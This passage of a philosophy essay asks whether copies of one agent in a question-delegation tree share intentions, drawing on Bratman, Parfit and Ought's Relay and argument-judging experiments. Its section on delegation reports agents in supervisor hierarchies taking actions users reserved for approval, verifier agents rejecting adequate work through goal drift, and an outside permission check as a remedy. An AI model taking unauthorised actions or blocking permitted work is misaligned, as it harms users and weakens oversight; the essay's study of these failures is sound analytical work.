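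The written words may supply some of the missing commitment. Once a coding agent has written "1. Find hotels near the station", that step is part of the text it works from, and the steps it might have written instead are not. Writing the step settles on one option, but it doesn't show that the agent would resist reopening the question. Someone could test that by having a model plan the lodging, then adding a slightly cheaper hotel to its text in some runs and a much cheaper one in others. A model with a stable intention should mostly ignore the small saving and reconsider when the saving is large, rather than ignore both or switch hotels every time.

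A test like this fits the view of Friedman and Duede (2026), who in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* consider methods that look for beliefs and intentions inside a model too fragile. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* denies that language models can plausibly have the kinds of intentions that give words their meaning. Even if that is right, a model might still plan a trip, because sticking to a plan is a different ability from meaning something by a sentence. There is reasonable evidence of planning in a single model call, but whether it commits to its plans remains open.

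### Intentions from before the copying

Every copy has all the intentions Hugh had when the machine stored the snapshot. Parfit (1982) imagines a Replica, a future person who is not Parfit but is fully continuous with him. The Replica inherits his memories and intentions and takes up his life where he left off. If the snapshot was taken at five past nine, after Hugh agreed to plan the trip, each new copy is in the Replica's position. It remembers deciding to plan the trip and doesn't need to decide again.

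Whether this is still Hugh's intention depends on how we count. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) imagines that surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both resulting people have his character and seem to remember his life, but they can't both be him, since they are two people. Yet if only one half had survived, most of us would say he had survived, and Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" He concludes that the man's relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even though it isn't identity.

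The same reasoning applies to an intention. The museum copy might abandon the trip while the hotel copy carries on, so each must have its own intention. But neither copy formed its intention afresh, and each has it for the same reason that Hugh would still have had it a few minutes later. So with the later snapshot, Hugh's one intention continues as a separate intention in each copy.

Another of Parfit's cases is even closer to the tree. He imagines that he can disconnect the two halves of his brain at will, and that near the end of a maths exam he sees two ways to tackle the last problem. He divides his mind so that each half can try one method, then reunites the halves and writes out the better result. While the halves are apart, each stream of consciousness remembers the decision to divide and which calculation it has to do. After they reunite, he remembers doing both calculations.

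The tree lacks both features. A snapshot can't specify which part of the work each copy will do, because every copy gets the same snapshot, so each copy has to learn its part from a message. The copies also never reunite. The root receives the lodging copy's answer but never remembers choosing the hotel. Parfit thinks the reunion and the single body together made it natural to speak of one person throughout the exam.

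The copies may also inherit an intention that most of them can't carry out. Suppose Hugh's intention at five past nine was "I will plan this trip". A copy that wakes up with that intention and reads a question about museum tickets can see that it won't be planning any trip, because it has 15 minutes, a small question and no way to reach most of the tree. By Bratman's rule it must reconsider, because it now believes that it can't do what it intends. So every copy starts with the intention, but most lose it once they have read their question.

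Parfit's concept of quasi-intention solves this. He introduces it because perhaps a person can, strictly speaking, intend only their own actions. A quasi-intention is like an intention, except that someone else may carry it out. If Hugh quasi-intends that whichever copies the machine runs will plan the trip between them, the copy that is asked about museum tickets has no reason to drop the quasi-intention, because it has only learned which part of the planning is its own. Ordinarily, I can't get someone else to do something merely by intending that they do it. Hugh can, because his copies start with his intentions and will act on them unless they change their minds.

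So the wording of Hugh's decision matters as much as its timing. To last, it has to allow for his being copied.

Copies made from the earlier snapshot, taken at five to nine, inherit nothing about the trip. They do inherit Hugh's standing policies, which are general intentions he applies in case after case, such as checking his sums or admitting when he is guessing. These policies persist from copy to copy, and a parent can rely on them without mentioning them in a question. The intention to find out what museum tickets cost is new in each copy that has it.

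Policies also raise the question of whether a copy would follow one when breaking it looked better. Bratman discusses this using a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you really intend to drink a toxin that afternoon, which would make you ill for a while. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon you have nothing to gain from drinking. If you can foresee this at midnight, it is hard to see how you could form the intention.

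Edward McClennen thinks a rational person could follow a general policy of carrying out such plans, and would therefore drink the toxin and be rich. He describes the problem as one of coordinating "different time slices of oneself". Bratman disagrees. He thinks you should reconsider a plan if it is obvious to you that abandoning it would be better, even counting the time and effort of thinking again, and you have no reason to distrust your judgement. Refusing to reconsider would treat sticking to plans as an end in itself, when the only justification for the habit was that it usually served you well.

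Hugh's copies could face a milder version. Suppose he has a policy of answering only the question he is asked, so that parents can combine the answers without reading through extra remarks. Since the copies have the same mind, a parent can expect its children to follow this policy only if it would do so in their place. Now suppose a copy that was asked about ticket prices learns that the museum is closed all week. On Bratman's view, it should obviously break the policy and report the closure. A copy that followed McClennen would leave the closure out if the policy worked well enough overall.

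Bratman suspects the answer is different for someone designing a machine. A designer can build in whichever strategy for reconsidering works best in the long run, without having to justify each case to the machine. The designers of a software agent could therefore make its policies more stable than Hugh's, and possibly more stable than they should be.

The philosopher Brian Hedden would reject the assumption that Hugh's decision at nine o'clock rationally constrains later choices. On his view, called time-slice rationality, what a person ought rationally to do depends only on their state of mind at that moment. Their own past attitudes matter in the same way as other people's. One of his reasons is that when a person is duplicated, it can be unclear which later person, if any, is the same person as the original.

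If Hedden is right, a copy can treat the decision it remembers as advice from a well-informed stranger and drop it without being irrational. But the same is true of Hugh himself the next morning, so this is not an objection to the tree in particular. The test also has a more modest purpose, to check whether the copy is still disposed to leave the matter settled. A snapshot preserves that disposition whether or not losing it would be irrational.

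In later essays, Bratman argues that plans help tie a person's life together, because an earlier plan refers to a later action and that action refers back to the plan. On this view, a copy that loses Hugh's intention also loses part of what ties it to Hugh. A copy that remembers Hugh's decision can refer back to it, but the decision referred to the copy only if Hugh had copies in mind when he made it.

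### Plans passed on in writing

After the snapshot, copies in the weak tree can pass anything new to each other only through questions and answers. Suppose the root has decided to keep lodging below $450 because it wants to spend more on evenings out, and it writes both the limit and the reason into its question. The lodging copy reads this and resolves to stay within the limit. This is a new intention, although it has the same content as part of the root's plan and exists because the root wrote the limit down.

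The traveller's spouse, who arranges to be at the airport on Sunday, is in the same position. She forms a plan of her own that fits his. The root and the lodging copy understand each other better than most couples do, so a few words may be enough, but the lodging copy still has to decide for itself whether to act on them. It could also read the message and decide that the $450 limit was silly, which can't happen to an intention just because it persists.

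A written plan has a larger role when the reader takes over the writer's own task, as in Ought's handovers. In the autumn of 2018, an experiment called Relay tested with people whether a plan can survive when only a page of notes is left of it. Each programmer worked for up to ten minutes on a problem that combined mathematics and coding, then passed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of it. One player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for such a problem.

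The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems and solved four, working a combined 48 hours. Only 25 of the problems had a chain of more than five people.

This comes to an average of 72 minutes per problem. The organisers warned against comparing that with the 20 to 90 minutes for someone working alone, because most of the problems remained unsolved and nobody knows how long the relay would have needed to finish them. The players were also new to this way of working and might have improved with practice. The organisers thought a relay of inexperienced players was probably less efficient than one person on problems like these, but they hadn't made a rigorous comparison.

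How the turns went is more informative about written plans than the totals are. On one problem, players built quickly on each other's work and had the answer after a few turns. On others, the notes grew until reading them took up most of a turn. One player remembered needing the full ten minutes to read a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a specific task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers that one problem needed, which someone could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

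Players adapted by marking which notes a newcomer could skip, and some spent their turns tidying up and writing down what to do next. But a player who writes the prime test because an earlier player asked for it in the notes has taken on one step of a plan and may know nothing about the rest. In such a chain, the whole plan might exist only in the document.

The longest chain had 41 players and nearly seven hours between them. They made substantial progress but still failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code that stayed there until the end. Written material can evidently last a long time, but this line lasted because no one had time to find the mistake, and players couldn't tell from the code which lines someone had thought hard about and which were slips.

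On Bratman's theory, each of these players may have behaved reasonably. It makes sense for a player with ten minutes to trust code that others have worked on for hours, just as it makes sense for the lodging copy to keep its hotel. But a habit that is good for each player can be bad for the chain. Bratman judges habits of reconsideration by how well they serve one person over the long run, and that person both does the rethinking and benefits from it. In the relay, a player who stopped to check everything would have used up a whole turn, and only later players would have benefited.

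Relay was a line of people rather than a tree. Its players were strangers with no snapshot in common, so it tested writing on its own. Copies of Hugh would at least know how Hugh takes notes, and one Relay player compared playing to returning to his own project after a break. Even so, a copy who picks up another copy's notes forms an intention from what it reads, and how closely this matches the writer's intention depends on the notes.

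### Copies that can answer again

In a strong tree, the root can ask a follow-up question to a version of the lodging copy that remembers recommending the hotel. This copy clearly has the same intention as before. It decided on the hotel, stopped, and started again with the decision, the reasons for it and a reluctance to reconsider it all intact. No tree comes closer to the case of the man who keeps his plan to visit his sister from one month to the next.

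However, the root can also send two different follow-ups to the same stored version, such as one about parking and one about breakfast. This creates two successors that both remember choosing the hotel, and Parfit's reasoning about division applies again. The intention continues in each, and either could now drop it without affecting the other.

The root can also get around a copy's intention by consulting an earlier version of that copy. Suppose the root dislikes the hotel, and the lodging copy reasonably refuses to reopen the question to save $20 a night. With a colleague, the root would have to argue or give way. In the tree, as with A and A′, it can go back to the version stored before the decision and ask again. The copy that chose the hotel really does resist reconsidering, but the stored version hasn't decided yet. How long an intention lasts in such a tree therefore depends partly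 on the agent that has it and partly on whoever chooses which version to run.

With human workers, whoever takes the follow-up has only a record to go on, so the intention is again a new one based on written notes. Language models are harder to classify. When a model resumes a conversation, it has only the text to go on, like a player in Relay. But the same model processing the same text will reach essentially the same internal state as before, which no human reader of notes can do. So if the model had anything like an intention at that point in the text, it has that intention again when it resumes.

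This holds only for the complete text. In the recursive model of Yang and colleagues, the parent's plans can persist while it waits, but the child's context is gone once it has answered. If the parent needs more information about the hotel, it has to query a new child, which starts with no record of the hotel.

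## Check whether each copy intends the joint activity

A copy can keep an intention long enough to answer its question, but Bratman's first building block also restricts what that intention is about. Each traveller must intend that *the two of them* travel to Boston. It isn't enough for each to intend to go there himself, even if he is sure the other will be on the same plane.

Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, explains the difference between expecting and intending a joint activity with another version of Gilbert's pavement example. A stranger keeps pace beside two friends who are walking together, knowing that all three will probably reach the next corner. He may still be looking for a way to hold the friends up without touching them. He expects all three to get there but doesn't intend it. If he did, he would look for ways to bring it about and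 rule out anything that would prevent it. A copy that intends the joint activity must do the same.

On Bratman's account, a person's intention to do the joint activity covers their own part and includes an idea of who "we" are. This idea can be loose. Someone in a park may intend that "those of us in this part of the park" run towards a crashed plane, without knowing who the others are or how many there are. So a copy doesn't need to know that its tree has thirteen members. It may still seem odd that one copy could settle what thirteen do. *Conditional Intentions and Shared Agency* (Rachar 2023) addresses this problem by making each participant's intention conditional on the others'.

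The description of the joint activity, J, must not presuppose a shared intention. "Producing a travel plan" qualifies, since thirteen strangers could produce one if somebody collected their answers. But every copy must also have enough information to think about J, and a copy in the weak tree sees very little.

### The root's question

The obvious J is the one the root has in mind, that we plan a trip to Boston for two on no more than $1,200. The lodging copy knows that two people need somewhere to stay for three nights, but not what the whole trip may cost. One of its leaves gets only the question "What does a double room at the Harbour Hotel cost per night in early June?" This leaf can't intend that we plan the trip, because nothing it has read mentions a trip.

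Suppose the hotel's website also warns that a marathon will close the surrounding roads that weekend. A copy that intended the trip to go well would report this, because it affects how the travellers get around. The leaf was asked about a price, so it could do that task conscientiously without mentioning the marathon.

If Hugh remembers how the machine works, the leaf can guess that its question belongs to a larger one. It could then intend that we answer *whatever* the root was asked. But it can't look for means to an end it knows nothing about, or tell which options would interfere with that end. In practice, this intention could do little more than make the leaf answer its own question carefully.

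The obstacle is missing information, and either the later snapshot or the full chain of questions would remove it.

### The parent's question

A leaf that has never heard of Boston still knows that somebody wants an answer. We could therefore take J to be "that the two of us get this question answered", where "the two of us" are the parent copy that asks and the child copy that it asks. Both know of this goal and both have a part in it, since the parent has to write a clear question and use the answer, and the child has to find the answer. This J fits well with Ought's instruction to return whatever is most helpful to the agent that created you.

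But there are twelve of these activities. Every copy except the root has one parent, so the thirteen copies form twelve parent-child pairs, each with its own question. The root belongs to three pairs, the lodging copy to four and each leaf to one. The leaf pricing hotels and the leaf looking up museums do not share a pair.

Pairs that each share an intention don't form one group just because they have a member in common. A householder and a plumber may share an intention to mend a sink, and the plumber and a wholesaler may share an intention to get a part delivered by noon, but the householder and the wholesaler share no intention. Likewise, the lodging copy and its three children don't form a group of four, because no child has been told about the other two.

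A copy that cares only about its own pair can also do its job in a way that harms the whole. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "goal drift" when a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal. One common example is an agent that checks other agents' results and rejects some that are good enough, because it aims to approve only answers beyond doubt. In the Boston tree, a copy asked to check that a hotel is quiet might reject hotel after hotel over a single complaint about noise, not knowing that the travellers would happily put up with some noise to stay within $1,200.

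### A policy for answering questions

Hugh could also adopt a general policy before any request arrives: "We answer questions put to us in this way." As with his other standing policies, all the copies would have it, even if they were made from the earlier snapshot.

Taken literally, "we" would include every copy the machine ever runs, even one answering a stranger's tax question next year. A copy can narrow this to "those of us working under the same first question as I am". When any of the thirteen copies working under that question thinks these words, it refers to all thirteen, even if it doesn't know what the first question was.

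The policy does guide a copy's planning to some extent. It rules out passing a question on unchanged forever, and it gives a parent a reason to write questions that make sense to someone who has read nothing else. Groups of people have to work out such habits together. In 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions in which seven to ten participants divided up questions, mostly from the reading section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. They needed norms about, for example, whether to use all the time available for a question or return what was left. When Ought reported on the sessions, participants had proposed norms but did not yet follow them consistently. Hugh's copies could skip this stage, since they would all start with his norms.

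Still, the policy is a very thin J. It is the same whether the root was asked to plan a holiday or forge a passport, and the leaf can't use it to work out whether the marathon matters. Volunteers on a telephone helpline are in a similar position if they all intend that "we" answer every call. That is a real joint activity and affects how they arrange their shifts, but it doesn't help any of them decide what to say to a particular caller.

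The simplest weak tree can meet Bratman's first condition if J is the policy, but not if J is the Boston plan, because the leaf that prices hotels cannot intend that plan. Anyone who says the copies intend to plan the trip together is therefore claiming more than the tree supports.

### Thirteen copies with the same thought

The copies don't share an intention just because they have the same mind and each reads its question and thinks "I will answer this". Thirteen office workers who all think "I'll have lunch now" haven't arranged to eat together. "I" and "this" refer to a different copy and a different question each time, so the thirteen copies have thirteen intentions about thirteen acts. The root's intention is fulfilled when the Boston plan is finished, and the leaf's is fulfilled when it reports a price of $140.

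Changing "I" to "we" doesn't necessarily make the intended activity joint. Ludwig (2015), in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, points out that "We intend to sing the national anthem" has two readings. Several people who have each chosen it for an audition could say this, and so could a choir. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, illustrate the same distinction with leaves. When leaves fall from a tree, each leaf falls, but leaves can together block a drain once without any single leaf blocking it. Hugh's policy has the same ambiguity. "We answer questions" could mean that each copy answers its own question, which makes thirteen answers, or that the copies together answer the one question that started the run. The policy describes a joint activity only on the second reading.

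A person can even have the group's overall result in mind and still not be acting with anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example of Searle's in which a business school's graduating class has learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand. Each graduate intends to do his part in helping humanity by pursuing his own interests. The graduates have matching intentions and matching beliefs about how everyone's efforts add up, but they aren't cooperating. A copy that thinks "I'll do my question well and the tree will take care of the rest" is much like one of these graduates.

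Ludwig gives a harder case, in which the intentions really do have joint content. Four neighbours whose flats open onto a courtyard have each chosen the national anthem for an audition. Each knows that the other three will practise it at six with their windows open, but doesn't know that they know the same about him. Each intends that the four of them sing it together, and plans to bring this about by joining in. At six they all sing, as each intended, but they don't share an intention, because none of them sees the others as knowingly taking part. *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (2007) similarly denies that a collective intention is just the sum of individual ones. So if all thirteen copies have Hugh's policy, that satisfies the first building block but leaves the others untested.

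In a weaker sense, the copies clearly do plan the trip. Butterfill and Sinigaglia say that several actions have a collective goal when, taken together, they are directed to one outcome. An intention could direct them, but so could a habit, a biological function or some other arrangement that coordinates the actions so that they would normally produce the outcome. Biologists can therefore say that ants have the goal of feeding the fungus they grow before anyone knows what goes on inside an ant. The pattern of questions and answers in the Boston tree directs thirteen pieces of work towards one plan, so the plan is their collective goal even if no leaf has been told about it. This is probably why it sounds natural to say that the copies are working together.

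*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes agents that each had their own task and access to a common store of notes. Nobody had told them the store was shared. When an agent saw another agent's entry in a list, it went on to read another agent's work in 213 of 215 runs in one version of the experiment and 280 of 286 in the other. The agents succeeded jointly only through the store, but the paper explicitly does not conclude that they intended to coordinate.

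### Judging one step of an argument

A tree could fail this condition and still work well if its leaves can be useful without seeing the root's question. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument correctly when each of them sees only a small part of it.

An expert read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then built a case for it from smaller claims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step of the case. Some judges saw the main claim and the smaller claims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if the smaller ones were true. Others saw one smaller claim with its quotations and estimated how likely that claim was. Nobody judging a step saw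 the review or the other steps alongside it. The group accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims, using 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw a claim without an argument gave a median estimate of 50%, whether the claim was true or false. With the full arguments, which averaged about four steps, the group accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so 91% of the claims it accepted were true. But it missed more than half of the true claims, and its overall accuracy was 69%.

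These figures depend heavily on how Ought combined the judges' estimates, which varied widely. After seeing the data, Ought chose a strict rule, which passed a step only if roughly the lowest estimate was above 23%. Under another rule it tried, only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Many participants also judged several steps of the same argument, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgments when people said it had influenced them.

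Even with these reservations, some judges plainly helped expose a false claim by rejecting a single bad step. A judge could do this while intending only to say whether two quotations supported a sentence. The researchers had the larger purpose in mind, and their rule combined the separate judgments into a verdict. The same could be true of a leaf that prices a hotel.

One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and its supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats". A judge who saw only these quotations could reasonably accept the claim. The rest of the review showed that the activists were adults, one of them a college graduate, but that evidence was spread across the text and hard to fit into a short quotation. Ought found other cases where judges overlooked a gap in the evidence because a step was still too complicated. Dividing work seems to go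 best when each part means the same thing on its own as it does in context. A hotel's price does, but whether the hotel is "convenient" depends on what the travellers want to do.

### Losing the purpose on the way down

A parent could try to give its children a view of the whole by describing the purpose in each question. They would then describe it to their own children, and so on down the tree. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* grants that in a long chain of well-meaning assistants delegating to one another, the one a hundred layers down will by default have an extremely distorted version of what the operator cares about.

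*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple model of such losses. If each handover loses a share *ε* of what the first person intended, then after *k* handovers

share lost = 1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ

If each handover loses 3%, about 14% is gone after five handovers, 26% after ten, and 95% after the FAQ's hundred layers. The 3% is an assumption chosen for illustration, and the model treats every handover as equally risky.

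Experiments suggest that handovers vary widely in how much information they preserve. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had language models pass on a brief containing twelve facts, each rewriting the message from the model before it. After six rewrites by a strong model, at least 97% of the facts remained on average, whatever the message format. A small model kept between 61% and 82%. When Zeng planted a wrong name halfway through, it survived the remaining three rewrites in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format, so faithful handovers can also preserve mistakes.

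Zeng's models were told to pass on everything, but a parent in the tree is supposed to write a smaller question and leave out what the child doesn't need. The agents in *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a job closer to the parent's. They carried out 600 office tasks in which the user wanted some work done but reserved certain actions for later approval. For example, agents might be asked to check and prepare a batch of payments but not pay anyone. A single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks. When supervisors divided the work among other agents, this happened in 11.7%. The rate rose with the number of supervisor levels, from 2.7% with one to 19.8% with three, even though the deeper hierarchies completed more of the work.

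The agents at the bottom usually received the goal but often not the user's limits. More than 70% of these losses happened at the first handover, however many levels followed. Extra levels mostly gave more agents the chance to act on an earlier omission. But the deeper hierarchies also had more agents and handovers, so depth alone may not explain the difference. If the Boston tree behaves similarly, the $1,200 limit is most likely to be lost when the root writes its first three questions.

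The FAQ replies that Christiano wants assistants to be corrigible and isn't relying on the purpose to arrive intact. Corrigible assistants, in this sense, are very cautious about whether they are really helping and ask their overseer when unsure. He believes this attitude has a simple core, and that an agent with enough of it will want more. But the attitude might also get distorted, and the FAQ says he would be far more pessimistic about his whole agenda if it turned out that AI systems couldn't safely learn it or didn't reliably keep it.

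The FAQ is about a series of newly trained agents, each possibly a little less cautious than the last. Copies in a single tree have an advantage here, because a copy a hundred layers down starts from the same snapshot as the root and is exactly as cautious as Hugh. In the weak tree, however, it has no one to ask. It can use its one answer to say "That depends on what this is for", and its parent can then start a new copy with a better question. But this only helps if the copy notices that something is missing. The leaf pricing the Harbour Hotel has a clear question with a definite answer, so it has no reason to suspect that there was a $1,200 limit.

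Xu and colleagues tried a remedy that doesn't rely on agents noticing anything. A separate component, outside the hierarchy, checked every action against permissions drawn from the user's original request. This reduced unauthorised actions for every combination of models they tested, and lowered the completion rate by only 1.6 percentage points overall. Passing the permissions down from agent to agent worked much worse, because the agents kept tightening them until they blocked necessary work, which lowered the completion rate by up to 36 points. An outside check like this could keep the Boston plan under $1,200 even though the leaves would still know nothing about the trip.

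## Check whether the intentions refer to and depend on one another

An outside check can keep thirteen copies within a budget without connecting their intentions. Two of Bratman's building blocks concern those connections. Interlocking means that each participant counts on the other's intention to help bring about the joint activity, and persistence interdependence means that neither intention would normally outlast the other. An intention can refer to another without depending on it, so the two conditions need separate tests.

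### By way of the other's intention

The travellers who plan to throw each other into the boot of a car don't have interlocking intentions, because each plan would work just as well on a companion who wanted to stay at home. A parent in the tree could do something similar. Suppose the lodging copy needs someone to compare forty room prices. It knows that Hugh finds prices tedious but can't resist a number puzzle, so it disguises the comparison as a puzzle. By solving it, the child gives the parent the comparison without ever intending to help anyone compare prices.

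When the root instead asks honestly for lodging below $450 and explains that the travellers want money left for evenings out, it is counting on a reader who will try to help, since the explanation would be wasted on anyone else. The lodging copy's intention can likewise refer to the asker's. The copy knows that someone asked, and if it remembers how the machine works, it can infer that this was Hugh or another copy of him, who wants to use the answer. It may not know the asker's larger plan, but it doesn't need to if the joint activity is only getting this question answered together.

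So the intentions of a parent and its child can interlock over the question that passes between them, but not over the Boston plan. The root can't intend to produce that plan through the leaves' intentions to produce it, because the leaves in the weak tree have no such intentions.

The interlocking condition may also count cases that are not shared intention. *Joint Action*, a set of lecture notes on Bratman's theory, describes two bitter rivals, Ayesha and Beatrice, each with one wrist handcuffed to the steering wheel of the same moving car. Ayesha intends that they drive off a cliff and plans to force Beatrice at gunpoint. A jolt throws the gun out of reach, but she then realises that Beatrice intends exactly the same thing. She keeps her intention and now plans to fulfil it by way of Beatrice's intention instead of the gun, yet the two hardly seem to be acting together. The lecturer once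 considered this a counterexample to Bratman but is no longer sure.

In another case from the notes, two players steer a ball by tilting a table, and each can tilt it along only one axis. One wants the ball to hit a red square and the other wants it to hit a blue cross. Each player's plan depends on the other's tilting. According to the notes, the players are not acting as one, mainly because each treats the other's intentions only as obstacles or opportunities.

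The root and the lodging copy are a little like these players, since the root's goal is a trip and the copy's goal is an answer. The root would accept the same answer from a search engine, but that doesn't show it is merely using the copy, because a traveller who needs a friend's help to board a plane might be just as happy with a ramp. A better sign is whether the root supports the copy's efforts, such as by explaining what the answer is for. In the weak tree, it can do this only when it writes the question.

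### Seventy-eight pairs

Thirteen copies form 13 × 12 ÷ 2 = 78 pairs. Sorting them by their places in the weak tree gives this list, in which "refer" means that a copy's intention picks out the other copy in particular:

| Pair | Number | Example | Do they refer to each other? | If one gave up partway, would the other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | 12 | Root and lodging copy | Yes, as "the copy I asked" and "whoever asked me" | The parent might, after reading the reply; the child would not |
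| Siblings | 12 | Lodging copy and travel copy | No | No |
| Root and leaf | 9 | Root and the leaf pricing hotels | No | The root might, if the leaf's parent reported the failure; the leaf would not |
| A copy and its sibling's child | 18 | Travel copy and the leaf pricing hotels | No | No |
| Leaves with different parents | 27 | The leaf pricing hotels and the leaf looking up museums | No | No |

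The lodging copy may well guess that it has siblings, since it knows how Hugh divides up questions. But it doesn't know that anyone is looking for a flight, so it can't plan by way of the travel copy's intention to find one.

Hugh's general policy would extend the references much further. If the joint activity is answering questions in the agreed way, each copy can intend that "those of us working under the same first question" answer it through everyone's commitment to the policy. This intention covers the museum leaf without singling it out, and all 78 pairs interlock in these general terms. It also excludes the equivalent of the car boot, since a copy with this intention wouldn't want its siblings to be tricked into answering.

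It is hard to say whether such a general reference is enough. Bratman builds his conditions for two people and sets aside the complications of larger groups.

### Make one copy give up

The last column of the table concerns persistence interdependence. The lecture notes *Two Objections to Bratman* quote a fuller definition from Bratman's 2014 book, which adds a reason for the dependence. The intentions must last or lapse together *because* each participant will know whether the other still intends the joint activity and will adjust as a rational planner would.

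The knowledge requirement matters a great deal for copies. Suppose the snapshot caught Hugh at the end of an exhausting day. All thirteen copies might give up within minutes, whereas after a good night's sleep all thirteen might have carried on. Their intentions would last or lapse together even though no copy responded to another, just as two thermometers in the same room rise and fall together even though warming one doesn't affect the other.

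To separate dependence from a common cause, we can imagine changing one copy and leaving everything else alone. Some invented figures show how far apart the two can be. Say there is a 10% chance that the snapshot caught Hugh exhausted. An exhausted copy gives up 90% of the time and a fresh one 1% of the time, and once we know which kind of snapshot it was, what one copy does tells us nothing more about another. The chance that any given copy gives up is then

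0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099, or about 10%.

If we learn that the travel copy gave up of its own accord, we should suspect that Hugh was exhausted. The chance that the lodging copy gives up too rises to

(0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.01²) ÷ 0.099 ≈ 0.82, or 82%.

But if someone *makes* the travel copy give up, say by interfering with it after it has started, we learn nothing about the snapshot, so the lodging copy's chance of giving up stays at about 10%. The difference between 10% and 82% comes entirely from the copies' common origin, not from one copy responding to another.

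A copy might reason that the others think as it does, so if it carries on, they probably will too. Some decision theorists think that an agent should choose as though it were choosing for all its exact copies. However, the thirteen copies have different questions, and a good reason to abandon the one about hotel prices may not apply to the one about museums. Even if the reasoning worked, it would give the copy evidence about the others but would not give them a way to find out that the copy had stopped, which Bratman's definition requires.

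### The parent sleeps and the child gets one message

A parent and its child communicate, so they have the best chance of passing. They have reasons to depend on each other, like travellers who wouldn't enjoy the trip alone or who need help boarding the plane. The leaf's work on hotel prices is pointless if nobody wants the answer any more, and the root can't look up everything itself in 15 minutes. So the child would have good reason to stop if it learned that its parent no longer wanted the answer. But in the weak tree it can't learn this, because the parent stays frozen until the child replies.

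If someone altered the frozen root so that it would drop the trip as soon as it woke, the lodging copy would still spend its 15 minutes choosing a hotel and send its recommendation to a parent that won't use it. Unfreezing the root wouldn't help, because although it could then change its plan while it waited, it would have no way to notify the lodging copy.

In the other direction, the root's intention depends somewhat on the lodging copy's, with a delay. If someone makes the lodging copy give up after six minutes and reply "I've stopped looking", the root reads this when it wakes. It can no longer intend that it and *that copy* get the question answered. But it can ask a new copy the same question, and its intention to find the travellers somewhere to stay is unaffected. Someone going to Boston for a particular friend's company can't replace the friend so easily.

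The child's intention can also end too soon. It ends when the child answers, which is normally harmless because the child has then done what it intended to do. But suppose the lodging copy recommends "the hotel by the station" and two hotels fit that description. The root still intends that the question get an answer, but the copy that was supposed to share this intention no longer exists.

Agents who take turns can still share an intention. Two friends driving through the night, one always asleep while the other drives, can share an intention to reach Boston. If the road is closed, the driver can wake the passenger and talk about what to do. A child in the weak tree can wake its parent only by sending its answer, and the child is gone once it does, so the two can't talk about what to do.

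Bratman adds that an exchange of promises can make intentions depend on each other, but a parent and child in the weak tree can't exchange promises, at least not explicitly. If the child used its one message to say "I'll do it if you will", it would have no time left to do it.

The intentions of sibling copies depend on one another even less. If they work at the same time, nothing the travel copy does reaches the lodging copy. If they take turns, the travel copy might report that there is no way to reach Boston that weekend, and the root might then never ask about lodging. In that case the travel copy's failure prevents the lodging copy from existing, rather than causing it to give up.

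Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, remarks that people's intentions to act together needn't depend on each other at the outset, since someone has to start, but usually depend on each other to persist. The tree reverses this pattern. A child's intention depends on its parent's at the outset, because the child wouldn't exist if the parent hadn't asked, but afterward it persists without depending on the parent's.

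So no pair in the weak tree has persistence interdependence as Bratman defines it. Ludwig doubts that this should matter much. He argues that when the stakes are high, people can reasonably form interlocking intentions with little confidence that the others will persist, and even if their intentions don't depend on one another. If they all persist and the plan succeeds, it is hard to deny that they intentionally did it together. He also mentions saboteurs whose orders forbid them to contact each other during a mission, so they can't respond to one another.

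Like these saboteurs, the sibling copies cannot contact each other. But members of a sabotage team have normally heard about the mission and each other before they separate. If the machine took its snapshot at five to nine, before Hugh read the request, the lodging copy and the travel copy have had no such briefing. The comparison would be much closer if the machine took the snapshot at five past nine and Hugh had by then decided that his copies would plan the trip between them.

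### Who settles what several agents do

Bratman also uses interdependence to answer an objection to the idea that one person could intend what several people do. *How To Share An Intention* (Velleman 1997) starts from the difference between intentions and goals. An academic who knows she can't have both a research fellowship and a visiting professorship in the same year can still aim for both and let the institutions decide, but she can't rationally *plan* on having both. An intention settles a question, whereas a goal only gives someone a reason to try. People can settle only what is up to them, an idea Velleman credits to the philosopher Annette Baier.

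Suppose you and I are about to lift a heavy sofa, and each of us intends that we both lift it. My intention can't settle whether we lift it if that is still up to you. Velleman objects that a theory that relies on such intentions needs "more discretion than there is to go around".

Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, takes the stricter view that people can intend only their own actions. On this view, I can't intend that you buy me dinner, but I can intend to do something that might lead you to. Stoutland objects that Bratman's notion of intending *that* something happen is a technical one, made to allow several people's intentions to have the same content. He says ordinary intentions are intentions *to do* something.

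Stoutland thinks the intention behind a joint action must belong to the group. He holds that a string quartet can intend to play Mozart even though it has no brain, because when we attribute an intention to an agent, we are saying something about why it acts as it does, not locating a cause inside its head. Someone who agrees with him would have to ask what the whole tree intends, and connections between the intentions of single copies wouldn't answer that.

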